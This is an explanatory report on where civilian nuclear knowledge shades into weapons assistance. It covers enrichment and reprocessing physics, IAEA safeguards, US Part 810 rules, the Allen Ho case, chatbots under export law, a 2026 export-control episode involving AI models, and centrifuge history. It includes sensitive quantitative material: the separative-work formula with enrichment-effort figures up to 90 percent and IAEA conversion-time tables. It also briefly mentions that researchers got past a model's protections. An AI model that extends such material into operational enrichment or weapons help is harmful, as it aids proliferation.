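# Enrichment, Reprocessing and Reactor Simulation: Where Civilian Nuclear Knowledge Becomes Weapons Assistance

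## Why the same knowledge serves power stations and weapons

Nuclear power stations and nuclear weapons both release energy by splitting heavy atoms, and they depend on the same few materials. A country that learns to make reactor fuel therefore learns much of what it would need to make material for a bomb. Since 1945 governments have had to decide which parts of this knowledge anyone may publish, which parts need a licence and which stay secret. Developers of AI models now face a similar decision when a user asks an engineering question.

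In 1946 a board of advisers to the US State Department, chaired by David Lilienthal, studied how the world might control atomic energy. Its study, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, described peaceful and military development as "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". The overlap comes from the physics of two metals, uranium and plutonium.

### Fission and the chain reaction

Atoms of the same element all have the same number of protons but can have different numbers of neutrons, and these variants are called isotopes. Natural uranium is about 99.3 percent uranium-238 and 0.7 percent uranium-235, according to the safeguards glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2022), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. The three-neutron difference between them barely affects the metal's chemistry but greatly affects what happens when another neutron hits the nucleus.

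A uranium-235 nucleus that absorbs a neutron usually splits into two lighter nuclei, a process called fission. Fission releases heat and, on average, two or three new neutrons, which can split more nuclei in a chain reaction. The reaction is critical when each generation of neutrons is as large as the one before. Operators keep a reactor critical for months, whereas in a weapon each generation must be larger than the last so that the energy comes out almost at once.

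Uranium-235 is fissile, meaning that neutrons of any speed can split it. Only fast neutrons split uranium-238, and it cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. But a uranium-238 nucleus that captures a neutron turns, after two radioactive decays, into plutonium-239, which is fissile and occurs in nature only in traces. A reactor that runs on uranium therefore always makes some plutonium. Thorium yields another fissile isotope, uranium-233, in a similar way. US law classes plutonium, uranium-233 and uranium enriched in uranium-235 as special nuclear material.

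### From the mine to used fuel

The fuel cycle begins with uranium ore, which a mill concentrates into a powder called yellowcake. A conversion plant purifies the powder and changes its chemical form. An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235, and a fabrication plant makes the enriched uranium into fuel. After some years in a reactor, the used fuel contains leftover uranium, new plutonium and fission products, the intensely radioactive fragments of split atoms. The owner can store the used fuel for disposal or send it for reprocessing, the chemical treatment that recovers the plutonium and uranium.

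Most of these steps yield nothing that would work in a weapon. Enrichment and reprocessing are the exceptions.

Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent. Uranium below 20 percent is classed as low-enriched, and uranium at 20 percent or above as highly enriched. The IAEA calls highly enriched uranium "direct use" material because a state could make an explosive from it without enriching it further. The physics does not limit an enrichment plant to 5 percent, and a plant that starts from low-enriched uranium has less enrichment left to do. *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a 1993 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, noted that a covert purchase of reactor-grade uranium would in effect add to a country's enrichment capacity. The seller has already done part of the separative work, the standard measure of enrichment effort.

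Reprocessing separates the plutonium in used fuel from fission products whose radiation makes it hard to approach. Several countries reprocess so they can use the plutonium as fuel again. Plutonium from normal power reactor operation is harder to use in weapons because it is more radioactive than the kind weapons programmes produce on purpose, but the Office of Technology Assessment judged that it could still make a crude weapon of significant yield. It added that states seeking weapons had gone to great lengths to get the better material.

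The IAEA uses two measures to estimate how close each material is to a weapon. A "significant quantity" is the approximate amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. "Conversion time" is the time a state would need to turn the material into the finished metal components of a weapon.

| Starting material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
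| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in pure compounds, including unused mixed plutonium-uranium fuel | as above | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used fuel | as above | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

Inspectors use these figures for planning, and the times assume the worst case, in which the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. The quantities have also drawn criticism. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that people often misread them as the minimum for a bomb, and that the US Department of Energy uses a figure for plutonium half as large. If the IAEA adopted that figure, inspectors would have to visit about twice as often, which the underfunded agency could hardly afford. The 20 percent line is also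 disputed. Moore was responding to Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who had raised proliferation concerns about new reactor fuels enriched to just under 20 percent.

### Why the material is the hard part

The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that getting plutonium or highly enriched uranium was the greatest single obstacle for most countries that might want a weapon, whether measured by cost, resources or the risk of discovery. The cheapest non-secret programme able to make one bomb a year would have cost about $200 million in prices of the time. Secrecy made programmes far more expensive. Iraq, which pursued several enrichment methods at once and hid them, spent 10 to 20 times the cost of a minimal programme.

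Designing a device is also difficult, and the same analysts described a series of technical hurdles before even a single weapon would work. But producing the material is harder to hide. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) explains that enrichment and reprocessing give off detectable emissions or need large installations, while the final work on a weapon can be done in small laboratories. Monitoring has therefore concentrated on material.

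The production of weapons-usable material is the best place to look for a weapons programme, but inspectors and intelligence agencies can miss it. Western intelligence agencies failed to detect Iraq's electromagnetic enrichment programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and Iraq later buried some of the equipment in the desert to hide it from UN inspectors. The Office of Technology Assessment also expected gas centrifuges to make enrichment plants smaller and harder to find. A state that could buy or steal finished material would skip the slow work of producing it, so the office's analysts worried a great deal about leakage from the former Soviet Union, though they found no reliable evidence of militarily significant smuggling.

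### What the treaty allows and what inspectors check

The main international rules come from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) publishes the full text on its page *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, the only ones that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. These five promise not to help any other state get nuclear weapons. The other members promise not to make or acquire them, and accept safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. All parties promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

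In return, Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and the parties undertake to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and technical information. Article I forbids the five nuclear-weapon states to assist another state's weapons effort "in any way". The treaty has no rule for information that serves both purposes. It does not mention enrichment or reprocessing, and states have argued ever since over how far the right extends to them.

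Safeguards are the inspections and accounting by which the IAEA checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In a state with a comprehensive agreement, the IAEA looks for diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. Inspectors compare an operator's records with their own measurements, attach seals, install cameras and take environmental samples. India, Israel and Pakistan, which are outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, accept safeguards only on specified items. The IAEA found that those items stayed in peaceful activities in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, but this finding does not cover the rest of their programmes.

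*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) recorded its board's unanimous view that inspection alone could not provide security as long as nations ran the dangerous plants themselves. It cited an estimate that one gaseous diffusion enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, and it proposed an international authority to take over the dangerous work, which governments never created. Half a century later, the Office of Technology Assessment judged inspection more favorably, expressing high confidence that nobody was diverting significant amounts of material from safeguarded reactors, where inspectors can count fuel assemblies. Enrichment and reprocessing plants were harder to check because they handle material in bulk, as liquid, gas or powder.

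A state may also build up its civilian capability in full view of inspectors and then leave the treaty on three months' notice. Allison and Herzog use "hedging" to mean acquiring advanced technical capability under the legal cover of a civilian programme while putting off the decision about weapons. Inspectors could report such a state's material as correctly accounted for throughout, while its engineers learned more each year.

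### Three kinds of knowledge

Safeguards track nuclear material far better than they track knowledge. States that accept the Additional Protocol, a model agreement introduced in 1997, also agree to declare fuel-cycle research, but only research on developing a process or system, such as enrichment or reprocessing. The definition in the IAEA glossary excludes theoretical and basic scientific research. This distinction between basic research and process development is old, and it is useful to divide nuclear knowledge into three kinds.

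The first kind of knowledge is published principles, such as what fission is, which isotopes are fissile, and why enrichment works. Competent scientists around the world already knew the main findings in 1946, so trying to keep them secret was futile.

Engineering detail is knowledge of how to make a particular plant or process work. The 1946 board's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Oppenheimer, 1946), which the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote with four co-authors, explains how even theoretical knowledge could help a rival. It would rule out approaches that do not work, settle some features of the design, and let the rival pursue several steps at once. The board could not tell whether this would save a year or so or nothing significant, but a programme would still take many years. In 1945, a committee of seven scientists from the wartime bomb project had already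 sorted the secrets by this logic. It recommended releasing a large body of scientific fact promptly and basic theory eventually, but while there was no international control, it advised against releasing information on the manufacture of weapons or the design and operation of production plants.

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and find hard to pass on in writing. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that a few experienced people from a weapons programme could speed up another country's effort considerably, mainly by steering it away from designs that would fail. Stewart (2024) writes in *A Framework to Evaluate the Risks of LLMs for Assisting CBRN Production* that a lack of tacit knowledge often stops a novice from carrying out a complex task, and that it was still an open question whether a language model could hold and impart such knowledge. Much of the evidence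 on how strong this barrier is comes from the history of the gas centrifuge.

The boundaries between the three kinds shift as engineering details leak, age and end up in libraries. By 1993, the Office of Technology Assessment was listing the availability of information about early centrifuge designs among the reasons the technology might attract new proliferators.

### The gray zone

A gray zone is knowledge that is lawful and useful in civilian work but also makes a weapon easier to develop. It excludes a textbook account of fission, which any serious programme already has, and warhead drawings, which no power company needs. Most of the knowledge used to run the fuel cycle lies between these extremes. Some of it helps a weapons programme more than the rest, but the board of 1946 could not quantify how much a given piece helps, even with access to the wartime secrets.

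In 1974, India exploded a nuclear device, which showed suppliers that a state could misuse technology it had received for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 member governments. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's export rule covers material and specially designed equipment but not technology such as reactor design information, as Argentina pointed out on the group's behalf in a 2022 statement reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). The group's guidelines do cover technology, and they call for special caution in exports related to enrichment and reprocessing, which they treat as particularly sensitive. The guidelines are not binding under international law, so each member applies them through national rules, which in the United States include the Energy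 Department's Part 810.

Governments outside the group have complained that its rules, which they had no part in writing, deny them the benefits of nuclear technology. Its members reply, in a document reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, that restriction is the exception to a principle of cooperation, and that nearly all refusals have concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards.

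Four technical fields account for much of the difficulty. Isotope separation makes reactor fuel and can also make highly enriched uranium. Plutonium chemistry is used to recycle fuel and treat waste, and a state would also use it to extract plutonium from used fuel. Staff at fuel plants use criticality analysis to store and move fissile material without accidentally starting a chain reaction, and a weapons designer also needs to know how a mass of such material behaves. Reactor designers need neutron transport codes, which calculate how neutrons move through and react with materials, and the nuclear data libraries that supply the codes with reaction probabilities. The Office of Technology Assessment observed that a first-generation fission weapon does not require high-performance computers, and it ranked limits on exporting those computers well below limits on the technology for making fissile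 material.

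## How US law controls unclassified nuclear know-how, and the Allen Ho prosecution

The United States controls knowledge in these fields through four sets of rules, only one of which relies on secrecy. That one covers Restricted Data, which the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines as all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, or the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has declassified. Without that exception, the workings of every nuclear power station would be secret, and power companies could not operate openly. Restricted Data can also include a process that a private company invents, as happened with laser enrichment.

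Part 810 covers unclassified nuclear technology and assistance, and the NNSA administers it for the Department of Energy. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses exports of nuclear equipment and material under a separate rule, Part 110. Roughly, the commission licenses the reactor component, and the Energy Department controls the knowledge of how to design, make or run it. The fourth set of rules comes from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls dual-use items (goods and technology with both commercial and sensitive uses). The Department of Energy's *Export Control Compliance* describes this division.

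Different agencies can regulate parts of the same plant. In a pressurized water reactor, the steam generator counts as a nuclear component, so know-how about it falls under Part 810, while Commerce regulates the turbine that the steam drives. Part 810 doesn't cover an export that one of the other agencies has authorized, so in principle a company doesn't need two approvals for the same export.

### What Part 810 covers

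Section 57 b.(2) of the Atomic Energy Act prohibits anyone under US jurisdiction from taking part, "directly or indirectly", in developing or producing special nuclear material abroad unless the Secretary of Energy authorizes it. The Department of Energy implements this prohibition through its Part 810 regulations. *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2015), the current text, was their first comprehensive revision since 1986.

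The rule starts from a list of activities that includes chemical conversion and purification of uranium, thorium, plutonium and neptunium; fuel fabrication; enrichment; reprocessing; and the production of heavy water, which some reactors use in place of ordinary water. The list also includes the reactor vessel and what is inside or attached to it, the equipment that controls the reactor's power, and the components that carry its primary coolant. The rule does not cover mining or milling, and it mostly excludes fusion reactors.

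The Nuclear Energy Institute, the main US nuclear industry trade association, objected to having ordinary power reactors on the list. It wanted Part 810 to cover only technology specially designed to produce or process special nuclear material, such as enrichment plants, reprocessing plants and reactors built to make plutonium. The Department of Energy refused because light-water reactors, the most common kind of power reactor, also make plutonium, even though their purpose is to generate electricity. An engineer who helps a foreign company build a cheaper power station is therefore legally taking part, indirectly, in the production of special nuclear material.

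Part 810 defines "technology" as assistance or technical data required for the development, production or use of a listed plant or its specially designed equipment. Technical data includes blueprints, manuals and formulae, as well as algorithms and computer codes that can affect the production of special nuclear material. "Assistance" means instruction, skills, training, working knowledge, consulting services, or anything else the Secretary determines to be assistance. An adviser can therefore export technology by passing on tacit knowledge, without carrying documents or writing anything down.

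A person can export reactor technology without leaving the country. If an American company discloses it to a Chinese citizen in the United States, officials treat this as an export to China. The same applies to any foreign national, except lawful permanent residents and people with protected status, such as refugees.

### Who needs permission

For most of the listed activities, whether a company needs permission depends on the destination. The Secretary has issued a general authorization for 51 destinations. The latest addition is Thailand, which the Department of Energy (2026) announced in June. Companies need no advance approval for these destinations, but they must report their activities. For any other destination, they usually need a specific authorization, which the Secretary decides case by case. In 2015 the department kept China, India and Russia in this second group, despite objections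 from several companies.

Enrichment and reprocessing always need a specific authorization, even when the recipient is a close ally. Heavy-water production, fuel containing plutonium, and reactors designed mainly to make plutonium or uranium-233 also need one. The examples below come from the Department of Energy's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions*.

| Activity | Treatment under Part 810 |
|---|---|
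| Giving commercial reactor design technology to a company in France | General authorization, with a report |
| Giving enrichment or reprocessing technology to the same company | Specific authorization |
| Advising a company that is building new reactors in a country off the list | Specific authorization |
| Sharing safety practice with the operator of an existing, safeguarded reactor in India | General authorization, but the department must approve first |
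| Showing foreign visitors only the parts of a power station that the public can see | Outside the rule |

The department deliberately treats the two kinds of advice differently for countries not on the list. It wants existing reactors to be safe everywhere, but it considers help with designing and building a new reactor a much higher proliferation risk.

To grant a specific authorization, the Secretary must find that the activity would not be "inimical to the interest of the United States". The State Department must agree, and the Secretary must consult the Defense and Commerce Departments and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Secretary cannot delegate the decision. The factors include the country's standing under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, its safeguards, how much the assistance would add to what the country can already do, and whether it could get comparable help elsewhere. The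 last two resemble the arguments AI developers now make about uplift. Under Part 810, they can help justify an authorization but don't remove the need for one.

### Public information and fundamental research

Part 810 does not apply to publicly available information or technology, or to the results of fundamental research. Information is publicly available if anyone can get it without restriction. The Department of Energy's *Guidance to the Revised Part 810 Regulation* (2016) gives books, magazines, marketing brochures and open presentations as examples. Information that a customer can get only from the seller, and cannot pass on without permission, does not qualify. An academic paper qualifies before publication if its authors have clearance to release it and clearly intend to publish all the results.

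Part 810 exempts fundamental research, which is basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. The exemption depends on the freedom to publish. In one of the Department of Energy's examples, a university plans to model a proposed reactor design, continuing earlier work with a foreign-owned company. The work is exempt if the university will make all the results public, but Part 810 applies to the same modelling if the company can review the results and withhold what it regards as a trade secret. This is odd as a nonproliferation rule, since a foreign government could learn more from the exempt project than from the controlled one. It makes more sense as a rule about open science, which the Atomic Energy Act also tells the department to encourage.

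The exclusion for public information has a limit that is important for AI. The department considered a company that wanted to give a foreign customer seminars based on published material from Nuclear Regulatory Commission databases. It said that the rule would not cover sharing the material itself, but that "interpretation or analysis" of it that is not itself public "may be subject to Part 810". An expert who combines public facts into a new judgement could therefore need permission to share it.

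### The suppliers' wording and the industry's complaint

The 2015 revision took many of its terms, including "technology", "development", "production" and "use", from the guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The guidelines also exempt information in the public domain, but their research exemption covers only basic scientific research, whereas the US exemption extends to applied research if the results are intended for publication.

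Companies complained that in other places Part 810 was broader than the guidelines. Several wanted "technology" to mean what is required for development, production *and* use, which they said would match the group's wording. The Department of Energy answered that it had chosen "or" on purpose, so that help with any one of the three would be covered. It added that Part 810 is based on American law and will differ from the guidelines in some important cases. The department moved towards the group's practice on enrichment, where the Secretary can approve a transfer only after the recipient's government has given written nonproliferation assurances.

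The industry's broader complaint was that the scope of Part 810 was unclear. The Nuclear Energy Institute called the phrase that lets the Secretary add to the list in the definition of assistance "vague and open-ended". It also asked for numerical thresholds that would exempt projects with only a small share of American technology. TerraPower, a reactor developer, pointed out that the rule controls reprocessing without defining it, which left companies unsure about some kinds of fuel research. Babcock & Wilcox, which makes reactor components, asked the department to publish a list of widely available technologies that companies could export freely to most countries.

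The department turned down all four requests. It said that listing every form of assistance was impossible, and that exporters could evade a closed list by renaming an activity. It considered percentage thresholds too mechanical because the facts of each case differ, and said a fixed definition of reprocessing might be too strict in some cases and too loose in others. It would not list widely available technologies because the Secretary's finding of no harm applies to the destination, not the technology.

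Each of these replies is reasonable, but together they confirm the complaint. The department kept its discretion and left companies to ask for advice when in doubt. It normally answers within 30 days, but only a written interpretation from its general counsel binds it, unless the Secretary authorizes another. The delay in getting a specific authorization annoyed exporters at least as much as the wording did, since reactor vendors in other countries were offering similar technology. The department promised to work on the delays separately. It also disputed the industry's estimate that the revision would cause a loss of about $10 million a year. It expected a net gain of about $20 million, because the revision made exports to some promising markets easier.

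### The case of Allen Ho

Criminal prosecutions under these provisions are rare (CNN, 2017). The best-known case was against Szuhsiung (Allen) Ho, a nuclear engineer born in Taiwan who had become a US citizen. He owned a consultancy, Energy Technology International, and advised the state-owned China General Nuclear Power, the largest nuclear power company in China.

Prosecutors said Ho recruited engineers in the United States between 1997 and 2016 to help the company design and make reactor components, according to the Chattanooga Times Free Press' *Nuclear engineer given 2 years*. The engineers also advised on fuel assemblies and the sensors that monitor a reactor's core, according to the BBC's *Jail term for US man who illegally shared nuclear tech*. The Justice Department said their help saved China time and money in developing new reactor types. Ho and the company paid the engineers and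 arranged their travel to China. At least one of them worked for the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, according to Courthouse News.

In April 2016 a grand jury in Tennessee indicted Ho, his consultancy and the Chinese company. The first count was conspiracy to take part in producing or developing special nuclear material outside the United States without the Energy Department's authorization. The second was conspiracy to act in the United States as an agent of a foreign government. Ho pleaded guilty to the first count in January 2017, and prosecutors agreed to drop the rest. He faced up to ten years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to King's College London's *US engineer sentenced in nuclear espionage case*. On 31 August 2017 Chief Judge Thomas Varlan sentenced him to 24 months in prison, a year of supervised release and a $20,000 fine (Department of Justice,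 2017).

The offence that Ho admitted did not require espionage or trade secrets, although much of the coverage used the language of spying. King's College London wrote of both, and IBTimes UK ran the headline *Taiwanese-American engineer jailed for 2 years after leaking nuclear secrets to China*. Ho insisted that he had not been trying to help China make nuclear weapons, but this was not a defence.

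Part 810 lists reactors because they make plutonium, and it treats consulting as assistance. China was not a generally authorized destination, so Ho needed the Secretary of Energy's permission, which he did not have. Prosecutors did not have to prove that anyone had disclosed classified information, since Part 810 covers only unclassified information. They also did not have to show that China's weapons programme had gained anything. China had possessed nuclear weapons for decades, and any gain from advice on power reactors would have been small.

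Whether Ho's two-year prison sentence was fair depends on what one thinks the rule is for. If it exists only to stop the spread of weapons, the case for the sentence looks weak, because the recipient was already a nuclear-weapon state and the work was for power stations. But the Secretary may also weigh American competitiveness and security more generally, and a licensing system works only if people cannot skip the application. The case also did not resolve the complaint that the rule is vague. Because Ho pleaded guilty, no trial examined which advice had broken the rule, or how much of what his experts said was already public.

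### A chatbot's answer under Part 810

Suppose an engineer in China asks an American company's chatbot how to improve a reactor component. The Energy Department wrote the rule and its guidance before such products existed, so how the rule applies has to be inferred from the text. The developer is under US jurisdiction, and the component is on the list. A reply that explains what to change closely resembles instruction or consulting. The definition of assistance does not require a human expert to provide it, and the Secretary could settle any doubt by determining that the reply counts. On that reading, the developer has transferred technology. The same would be true if the Chinese engineer were in Ohio, or if a French engineer asked about enrichment or reprocessing.

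Most replies would still be lawful because of the exclusion for public information, which covers a chatbot explaining what a textbook says. The law is less clear when the model produces something nobody has published, by comparing options for the user's own plant or combining scattered public findings into a design choice. That is close to the "interpretation or analysis" in the department's example of the seminars. Having drawn only on public information helps the developer's case but doesn't guarantee that the reply is lawful.

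The developer could argue that the chatbot's reply is itself generally accessible to the public, because anyone can ask the same question and share the answer. This argument has some merit for general questions. It fails when the user has supplied confidential plant data, because nobody else could then get the same reply. Accepting it in every other case would also exempt a consultant who gave free private advice to all callers, and the department can hardly have intended that.

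When companies asked for an exemption for sales and marketing, the Department of Energy replied that it looks at the content of a transfer, not the reason for it, so a civilian purpose would not exempt a controlled answer from the rule. Criminal penalties, however, apply to wilful violations. Ho spent years recruiting people for a client he knew, whereas a developer whose model answers millions of strangers may not know a user's nationality or notice that a reply broke the rule. A prosecution like Ho's seems unlikely on those facts, and civil penalties are more plausible. A rule signed in December 2022 set out the department's procedures for imposing them. The maximum that year was $112,131, and the department considers the violator's culpability when setting the amount.

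### The June 2026 letter

In June 2026 the US government used export controls for the first time to restrict foreign access to AI models. It acted under Commerce Department rules, not Part 810, and was concerned about hacking. The models were Anthropic's Mythos 5, which the company had released only to selected organisations because it could find security flaws, and Fable 5, a public version with added protections. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another American company had told officials that researchers had found a way past the protections.

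On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. The order was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell a single company that it now needs a licence for something. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), drawing on a copy seen by Bloomberg, reports that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) recounts that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones in that time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

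Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported abilities gave the second ground some factual basis. But the regulation concerns particular countries, and the firm knew of no precedent for using it against every foreign person.

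Their main objection was that using a model over the internet is not an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that customers who use software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology or source code, do not receive an export. Companies had relied on those opinions for years. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau authority over remote access. The bill would be unnecessary if the bureau already had that authority.

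Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* took the argument further. Disclosure to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if it "releases" technology or source code, and in 2016 the bureau explained that merely potential access is not a release. A user of Fable sends a prompt and receives a reply without seeing the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Commerce might answer that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its replies. The essay responds with an analogy to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code with great effort, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from this kind of export.

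The essay also discusses law professor Alan Rozenshtein's suggestion that each reply might count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled item. This theory fitted the June letter badly, because Lutnick had restricted the models as a whole and named no such item. It would fit a nuclear case much better. If a chatbot explained how to design part of an enrichment plant, the explanation itself could be the controlled technology, so nobody would need to decide whether the user had received the model. The objections lawyers raised in June would therefore do little to protect a developer under Part 810, where the strongest defence is that the information was already public.

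The Energy Secretary needs the State Department's agreement for a specific authorization and must consult three other agencies. Commerce, by contrast, sent its letter without review by other agencies, and Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the law required none, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 after what he called significant progress with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. He cited the bureau's new evaluation of the risk of diversion, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, and did not concede that Commerce had lacked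 the authority. A week earlier Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, had sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's powers.

Foreign users therefore no longer need a licence under the June letter, but Commerce could try the same theory again. Its next step on remote access was an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Because the licence requirement applies to the chips, Commerce can enforce it without treating a chatbot's reply as an export.

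## The gas centrifuge, from published report to black market

Much of the concern behind Part 810's strict treatment of enrichment is about the gas centrifuge, because a centrifuge plant uses little power and is easy to hide. American officials began trying to keep the centrifuge secret in 1960, after its essentials had appeared in an open report. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took improved designs from the Netherlands and later sold the technology to other governments. Scholars still disagree about how much the secrecy achieved.

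### How a centrifuge enriches uranium

A centrifuge works on the same principle as a cream separator. Operators feed uranium in gas form into a fast-spinning cylinder, where the heavier uranium-238 collects towards the wall and the lighter uranium-235 towards the axis, according to a history from OSTI, the Energy Department's technical information office. The machine then releases one stream slightly richer in uranium-235 and another slightly poorer. A single machine changes the mixture only a little and handles very little gas, so engineers link many of them in a cascade, where each stage passes its richer stream forward and its poorer stream back.

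The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or weapons material. In 1960, an official of the US Atomic Energy Commission told Congress that switching between the two meant "changing the plumbing" (quoted in Burr 2015, *The Gas Centrifuge Secret*, a collection of declassified documents). Companies have since tried other methods, including lasers, but the centrifuge dominates the world market, according to Acton in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*.

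To calculate separative work, engineers first give each kilogram of uranium a value that depends on x, the fraction of it that is uranium-235:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

The value is zero for an even mixture and rises as the mixture becomes purer in either direction. When a plant turns F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of enriched product and W kilograms of depleted leftovers, called tails, the separative work is the value of what comes out minus the value of what went in:

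Separative work = P·V(product) + W·V(tails) − F·V(feed)

By the formula, a plant that starts with natural uranium (0.711 percent uranium-235) and leaves 0.3 percent in the tails needs about 193 units to produce one kilogram at 90 percent, the level usually called weapons-grade. A convenient figure for reactor grade is 4.5 percent, the enrichment of Russian fuel for Iran's Bushehr power station according to AP's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026).

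| Enrichment reached | Uranium needed at this level for 1 kg at 90 percent | Share of the separative work already done |
|---|---|---|
| 0.711 percent (natural) | 218 kg | 0 |
| 4.5 percent (reactor fuel) | 21 kg | 69 percent |
| 20 percent | 4.6 kg | 90 percent |
| 60 percent | 1.5 kg | 98 percent |

The early steps take most of the effort because the plant has to process much more material. By the time the uranium is enriched enough for a power station, the plant has discarded about nine-tenths of what it started with. Leaving 0.2 percent uranium-235 in the tails instead of 0.3 percent changes the shares of effort by only a percentage point or two. The calculation covers only separation, not the time a state would need to rearrange its plant or build a weapon.

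### What Zippe carried in his head

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, tried centrifuges but abandoned them, partly because the trial machines kept breaking down. It used gaseous diffusion instead, which was reliable but extremely expensive. The Soviet Union put captured scientists to work on centrifuges. Two of them, the German physicist Max Steenbeck and the Austrian physicist Gernot Zippe, began to solve the mechanical problems that the Americans had not.

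The Soviets released Zippe in 1956 but did not let him take notes. At a meeting in Amsterdam the next year, he was astonished at how far behind Western researchers were. "I had it in my head," he recalled, as quoted in Electricity Forum's *Slender and Elegant, It Fuels the Bomb*. He then rebuilt the Soviet machine at the University of Virginia under US government supervision. The project and its 1960 final report were unclassified. The government then invited Zippe to become an American citizen and join its secret programme. He declined because the offer reminded him of his years in the Soviet Union, and he went back to Europe to work in industry.

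Zippe's work changed how American officials saw the centrifuge. Wellerstein (2012), in *Zippe's Centrifuges*, calls a history by the physicist R. Scott Kemp the best account he has read of how an abandoned wartime method became the main proliferation worry of the late twentieth century.

### The decision to classify

In February 1960 Union Carbide, which managed Oak Ridge National Laboratory for the government, estimated how long different countries would need to make highly enriched uranium with centrifuges. It estimated about five years for a highly industrial country such as Sweden, six and a half for an intermediate one such as Brazil, and about eight for a non-industrial one such as Egypt with help from an industrial country. In the same study, it reported no sign that anyone had successfully run even two centrifuges connected together.

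Secretary of State Christian Herter wanted the technology kept secret, and his officials set out to persuade West Germany, the Netherlands and Britain, which were all developing it. The United States had already stopped a German firm from supplying three laboratory centrifuges to Brazil in 1954, while the Allies still occupied West Germany. Brazil got them a few years later, after the occupation ended.

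Several people involved had doubts about secrecy. Arthur Hartman, a State Department official, warned that it could hold back development and make others suspect the Germans of secret military research. Wilhelm Groth, who led centrifuge research at the University of Bonn, thought secrecy came a bit late and would discourage investment. John McCone, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told Congress that controlling the secret might be "an almost entirely impossible thing" but was "worth trying".

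Jacob Kistemaker, head of the Dutch programme, pointed out that German researchers had already published widely on how gas flows in a centrifuge and even on cascades. But they had not released the practical know-how, which the American team thought was what needed protecting. British officials worried that the open literature might be enough for someone to make highly enriched uranium, even if uneconomically.

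That British objection exposed the plan's weakness. Charles Sullivan of the State Department explained to Congress that the aim was to classify "any further developments", because nobody could take back what was already public. Later improvements mattered a great deal to companies competing to sell reactor fuel, but a government that wanted a few bombs could do without them because it could put up with an inefficient plant.

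The secrecy campaign also drew public attention to the centrifuge. Someone leaked the confidential talks to a trade publication, which infuriated the Germans, and in October 1960 the story reached the front pages of the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*. Time's *Atoms at Retail* quoted Senator Albert Gore Sr.'s warning that weapons-grade material was now within reach of many nations. Even so, the four governments reached an unwritten understanding, later called the gentlemen's agreement, and the Dutch completed it in early 1961 by setting up their own classification system.

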